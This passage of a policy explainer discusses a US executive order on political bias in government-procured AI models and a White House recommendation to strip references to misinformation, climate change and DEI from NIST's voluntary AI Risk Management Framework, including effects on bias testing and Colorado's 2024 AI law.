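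- The two principles can conflict. Treating both sides of a dispute equally makes sense for the minimum wage, but it would produce a false answer about whether vaccines cause autism. Somebody has to decide which questions have a factual answer.

The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma but gives no example from the right. A supplier that wants to keep its contracts therefore has reason to worry more about offending the current administration than about political bias in that administration's favour. A later president could name a different dogma, and suppliers might then retrain their models to suit.

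### Rewriting NIST's risk framework

The White House's AI Action Plan, published the same day as the order, also recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. NIST published this voluntary guide in January 2023 to help organisations find and reduce the risks of their AI systems.

The effect depends on how much NIST deletes. In one passage of the framework, NIST asks organisations to prioritise diversity, equity and inclusion in their workforce when they manage AI risks. Removing it would change who works on those risks, but not necessarily what they test. NIST separately lists fairness, "with harmful bias managed", among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, and asks organisations to evaluate bias and document the results. If NIST also deleted these parts as references to diversity, companies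 would lose an official reason to compare how their systems treat different groups.

NIST's framework is voluntary, but lawmakers have relied on it. Colorado's 2024 law would have given some protection to companies that followed the framework. If the law had taken effect, NIST could have reduced what companies had to do for that protection by deleting a few paragraphs of the framework, without a vote in Colorado.
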